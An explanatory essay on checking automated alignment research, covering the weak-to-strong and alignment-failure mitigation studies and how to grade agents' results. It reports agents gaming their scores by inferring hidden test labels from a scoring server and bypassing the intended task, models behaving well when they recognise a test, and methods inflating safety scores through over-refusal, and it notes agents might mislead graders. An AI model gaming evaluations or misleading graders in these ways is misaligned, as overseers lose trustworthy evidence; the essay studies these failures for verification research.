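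## Automated alignment research: which results can be checked cheaply and which need expert grading

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. Some of it produces a score, such as how often a model agrees with a user's mistaken belief, and a laboratory can check that score by rerunning the test, without reading the agent's code. Other results are useful only if the agent did what its paper describes, and checking that takes the expert hours discussed in the previous section.

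### Score-checked and method-checked results

A result is score-checked if the only claim is that a model or a set of predictions reaches some score on a test the agent doesn't control. Suppose an agent submits a trained model and claims it gets 79% on a hidden test. If the model does get 79%, the claim is true even if the agent's paper describes a different loss function from the one in the code. The mismatch will still cause trouble for anyone who tries to reuse the method from the paper.

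A result is method-checked if its claim depends on the procedure. Suppose an agent does an interpretability analysis, which looks for the internal causes of a model's behaviour. It reports that switching off one component stops the model from lying, and concludes that this component causes the lies. If the code switched off the whole layer, the model did stop lying, but this doesn't show that the one component was the cause. Measuring the lying again wouldn't reveal the error.

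| Result | What a score can show | What depends on the method |
|---|---|---|
| A training method reduces some failure | The trained model does better on the test | Whether the agent kept to the rules, and why the method works |
| An interpretability analysis finds a cause | The behaviour changes after an intervention | Whether the code changed that component and nothing else |
| An audit finds no problem | The model behaved well in the recorded conversations | Whether the conversations really tested the behaviour |
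| An idea doesn't work | This run brought no improvement | Whether the agent implemented the idea properly |

Audits can go wrong in ways a human researcher would be unlikely to think of. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that tests a model for scheming, or covertly pursuing a hidden goal, and names the file "scheming_test.py". If the model sees the name, it may behave well because it knows it is being tested. The audit would then record a good score that is weak evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere.

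### Anthropic's weak-to-strong researcher

Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, chose a problem with a clear score. The task was to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The weak teacher had about 0.5 billion parameters and the strong student about 4 billion. In the main experiment, the models had to predict which of two chat answers was better.

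The score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's performance − teacher's performance) / (performance of a student trained on correct labels − teacher's performance)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct labels is right 80% of the time, a student trained on the teacher's labels that is right 70% of the time has a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.5.

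Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel, each starting from a different research direction. They shared findings and code, and sent their predictions to a server that held the test labels and returned the PGR. Two of the authors had spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, after 800 agent-hours of work that cost about $18,000.

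The comparison between the people and the agents is uneven. Two people working eight-hour days for a week put in 112 hours, and they tuned existing methods while the agents could invent new ones. But nobody has to read the agents' code just to check whether their predictions were accurate.

A high PGR doesn't mean the agents solved the intended problem, because several ways of raising it don't involve learning from a weak teacher. On a coding version of the task, agents wrote and ran tests for the solutions they were supposed to classify, so they needed neither the teacher nor the student. Agents also worked out test labels from the server's replies. If an agent changes its prediction for one item, resubmits and gets a higher PGR, the new prediction must be right.

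A grader looking for such shortcuts needs a short list of forbidden steps, which takes far less work than a full rubric. But Wen and colleagues predicted none of these shortcuts before they ran the agents, so a list written in advance would have missed them.

Unlimited submissions also let agents try many random seeds and keep the luckiest, so the authors recommend testing ideas on entirely new datasets. They tested two ideas on mathematics and coding. The best one worked on both, but the other worked only on mathematics.

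They then tried an idea with a PGR of 0.78 on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The best configuration improved the result by 0.5 points, which is within the noise, and the score doesn't show why the gain was so small. The idea may not work at that scale, but they suspect they failed to draw out what the model knew, because they had only asked it to choose between A and B in a single token. An expert would have to examine the implementation, and probably try a better one, to find out.

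Wen and colleagues say they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have spent proposing them, but they don't give the hours. They also don't report checking whether the code matches the described methods.

The post includes pseudocode for five of the ideas. One of these, with a PGR of 0.93, repeatedly adjusts the student according to how consistent its answers are on 200 unlabelled examples. The pseudocode specifies that these examples come from the training data, not the test data. If the real code drew them from the test data, the PGR might be just as high, and only someone who read the code would notice.

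### Ten alignment failures and 1,601 methods

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) applied a similar approach to ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's stated belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training). Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each kind for up to 48 hours. Across all ten, the agents proposed 1,601 methods, each with about half an hour of training on one processor.

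For each failure, the agents tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks at once. A method's score on a benchmark is the share of the gap it closes between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third gets zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 53%. A separate check rejects methods that clearly damage the model's general abilities.

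The best methods closed from 26% of the gap for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking (exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants). For all ten failures, the best method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety proposed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours per idea and could not revise it after seeing results. The agents' best method overtook the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison and point out that picking the best of about 150 noisy scores inflates the agents' result.

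The human baseline also depends on a faithful implementation. The researchers submitted written proposals, and the study's team turned them into code. The team says it implemented them faithfully, but doesn't report asking the researchers to confirm this. A discrepancy could have lowered a human score without anyone noticing. At the $150 an hour the study paid the researchers, two hours of checking per idea would have cost $9,000 in total.

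The study did include an automated check of whether agents implemented their methods faithfully. Before training, each agent wrote a short paper describing its method, which it couldn't change after seeing the result. A monitor compared this paper with the code and rejected the method if the code differed materially or the paper left out an important detail, such as a training setting. Approval applied only to that exact version of the code. The design is sensible and covers every submission, but the study reports no error rates against expert labels, so the monitor hasn't been validated.

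People checked the benchmarks by hand, inspecting about 25 examples and 25 model responses for each candidate to confirm that the labels were correct and that the benchmark elicited the intended behaviour. The study doesn't report how long this took. If it used 40 to 60 benchmarks and each example or response took two minutes to check, the work took 67 to 100 hours, or about three minutes for each of the 1,601 methods. Checking by score can take so little human time per method because hundreds of submissions share each benchmark, much as they might share a rubric.

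Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) describe the same experiments more cautiously in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a version of the paper that drops "reliably" from the title and claims only that the methods "largely" preserve general ability. The caution is justified, because instruction-following scores fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. The methods still passed the check because its samples were too small to detect drops of less than about 11 to 13 points.

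### When the score is a proxy

Benchmark results on resisting deception are a proxy for how a model behaves in real use, and a method can improve one without improving the other.

Chen and colleagues demonstrated this with prompt injection, in which hidden instructions are placed in the text a model is processing. They had agents optimise a single benchmark, and the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap. The same method closed 2.0% on a second prompt injection benchmark, −11.9% on a third, where it made the model worse, and 69.4% on a fourth. The score on the first benchmark did not predict where the improvement would carry over.

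An automated audit found a similar problem. In Petri, an open-source auditing tool, one model invents scenarios and talks to the model under test, and a judge then rates the worst behaviour from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5. The winning method scored 5.7, no better than a mid-ranked method, which scored 5.4. A method near the bottom of the ranking scored 8.1, so it made the model more deceptive in the audit even though its benchmark score was positive.

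A model can also look safe by refusing more requests. In a larger experiment on a 32-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring submission got 48.0 but refused too many harmless requests, and the best acceptable submission got 21.6. The researchers had foreseen this problem and added a check for it. Without that check, the agents' best score would have appeared more than twice as high.

More tests are the cheapest defence against methods that work only on their benchmark, and Chen and colleagues recommend optimising as many benchmarks as possible. Where no further test exists, an expert has to judge from the method itself whether the improvement will last, and needs an accurate description to do so. If the paper says that the agent trained on many kinds of attack but the code repeats one template, the expert will expect too much of the method. Even a correctly implemented method, though,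 can fail outside its benchmark.

### When the conclusion names a cause

In one experiment, Chen and colleagues tested whether the agents' success with sycophancy came from better training data or from a better training objective, the quantity that training tries to optimise. They repeated the search with different restrictions on what the agents could do.

| What the agents could use | Best share of the gap closed |
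|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on unaltered public data | 6.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on any permitted data | 4.5% |
| The same, plus a term comparing the model's outputs with those of a frozen copy | 18.7% |
| Any permitted method | 26.4% |

Freedom to create new data didn't help, while the extra term accounted for about two-thirds of the difference between 4.5% and 26.4%. They conclude that the objective matters more than the data, at least for this failure and this model.

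This conclusion holds only if the runs differed only as described. If a bug in the second run had made the training program ignore the agents' new examples, the 4.5% would still be an accurate score, but it wouldn't measure the value of new data. Because the agents build on each other's code, one such bug could hold back a whole run. An automated validator enforced the restrictions, and the study reports no expert check of the code. Each variant also had only one run, so Chen and colleagues can't tell whether the small difference between 4.5% and 6.0% is due to chance. They call the experiment a case study because it covers one failure and one model.

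An expert could begin by grading the best method from each run, which would take 48 hours at 12 hours per method, plus the time to write rubrics. This would confirm what those methods did. It would be weaker evidence that the restricted agents couldn't have done better, because that depends on all the methods that failed.

### Is evaluating alignment research easier than producing it?

Jan Leike, who later co-wrote the weak-to-strong study, argued in 2022 that evaluating alignment research is easier than producing it. If so, agents could produce the research while people concentrate on checking it. Joe Carlsmith's 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* discusses the wider plan. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute cite both among the inspirations for the research programme they criticise. They also credit Carlsmith with a possible alternative to evaluation,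 understanding model generalisation well enough to predict performance on tasks that people can't judge.

Wen and colleagues found verifying far quicker than proposing, which supports Leike. But they had picked a problem with a score, and the agents' ideas were still understandable. If training rewards only outcomes, they expect agents to produce ideas that are hard to verify. They also think the main bottleneck is moving to designing evaluations, so the time saved on checking methods may go into finding measures that agents can't exploit.

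Bowkis and colleagues base their objection on Leike's 2024 distinction between crisp tasks, which have clear criteria that experts agree on, and fuzzy tasks, which don't. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as whether a picture contains a bus. The dangerous ones are those that people systematically misjudge. In alignment, these include deciding what a test result implies about a more capable model, and combining many results into an estimate of whether that model is safe.

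They expect errors in agents' work on these tasks to be harder to catch than errors in human research. Training on human approval removes the mistakes reviewers notice and leaves the rest. Agents also make unfamiliar mistakes and may eventually use arguments that people can't follow. A large volume of work pressures reviewers to hurry. In most fields, later experiments expose such errors, but in alignment the first clear sign could be the behaviour of a dangerous model already in use.

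Their example of a crisp task is writing code for an experiment. Evidence on machine learning code suggests that even this is only partly crisp. PaperBench's best-value judge had an F1 of 0.72 on code development, and Dude, the strongest discrepancy search described earlier, still missed about a fifth of known discrepancies. Deciding whether a departure from the paper matters also takes judgement. Bowkis and colleagues also note that tasks which look crisp contain many small judgement calls.

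Leike's claim that evaluation is easier than production looks right in hours if the comparison is with a human researcher. Writing a rubric and grading a study takes an expert about 52 hours on the earlier assumptions, while a good paper can take months. But when agents do the research, grading can still limit how much of it anyone can trust, because grading can cost more than the agents do. Chen and colleagues put the model cost of one agent at about $4 an hour, excluding the processors used for training, so five agents working for the full 48 hours cost about $960. Twelve hours of grading at $150 an hour costs $1,800. Grading one submission by hand could therefore cost nearly twice as much as the model calls for a search that proposes 150 methods.

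The claim that agents' errors are harder to spot has less support so far. In Kirgis and colleagues' shadow evaluations, experts easily found serious faults in the agents' papers, and automated judges have found many discrepancies in agents' code. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current errors are easy to catch, but their argument is mainly about later systems. Counts of detected errors can't refute that argument either, because they omit errors that everyone missed.

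A fairer test would compare how often reviewers detect similar errors in human and automated work. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a useful way to study review in general, where non-experts judge work with different kinds of assistance and experts supply the correct answers. For code, the non-experts could be engineers who don't know the paper, and its authors could supply the correct answers.

The argument about combining evidence is stronger, and better faithfulness grading would not address it. Suppose ten studies each have a 20% chance of wrongly clearing a scheming model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten clear it is about one in ten million. But suppose all ten rely on the same assumption, which has a 5% chance of being false, and all would wrongly clear the model if it were. Then the chance is at least 5%, even if every study implements its method faithfully.

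Shared code can create the same problem, but in this case grading helps. In both Anthropic studies, agents could reuse each other's programs, so one faulty evaluation script could affect many results. By grading that script once, an expert checks part of every study that uses it. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people can check properly. Letting an agent pick the most important existing papers would be easier, but people would then have to trust its choice.

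### Few graders and expensive mistakes

Few people are qualified to grade alignment research. Chen and colleagues required recruits to have a year of technical experience and a paper on one of the ten failures, and the 28 people they recruited proposed ideas for only seven of the ten. If all 28 spent one eight-hour day a week grading, they would have 224 hours a week, enough to write rubrics for about four original studies and grade them. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study needed at most two days per failure and produced 1,601 methods. These are fairly short programs, but even at two hours each, checking them all would take the group 14 weeks on that schedule.

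Errors can also be unusually costly. Someone will probably notice when an unfaithful implementation produces a worse product, but when an audit wrongly finds a model safe, the developer may release it and see nothing wrong for some time. At $150 an hour, the loss at which a full check pays for itself rises from the $32,500 calculated earlier to about $49,000. A mistake in a study that supports the release of a frontier model could easily cost more than that, so the difficulty is finding the expert hours rather than paying for them.

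Automated judges may also have the faults under study. A sycophantic judge could accept a paper's confident description of its code, and a judge that conceals uncertainty could pass a leaf it had not understood. In the main experiments by Chen and colleagues, Claude models proposed the methods, checked them against the rules and carried out the Petri audits. The models under test came from other developers, but the study also used Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. When agent, judge and subject are so closely related, they may share blind spots. An agent might also mislead its grader, so error rates measured on honest mistakes could be too low.

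A laboratory can use expert labels to test directly for some of these faults. To check a judge for sycophancy, an expert could take code with a known discrepancy and pair it with two descriptions of the same method, one neutral and one that insists the implementation is correct. If the judge passes the code more often with the second description, its verdicts depend on how confident the agent sounds. The expert has to establish the discrepancy only once, and the laboratory can repeat the test on every new version of the judge.
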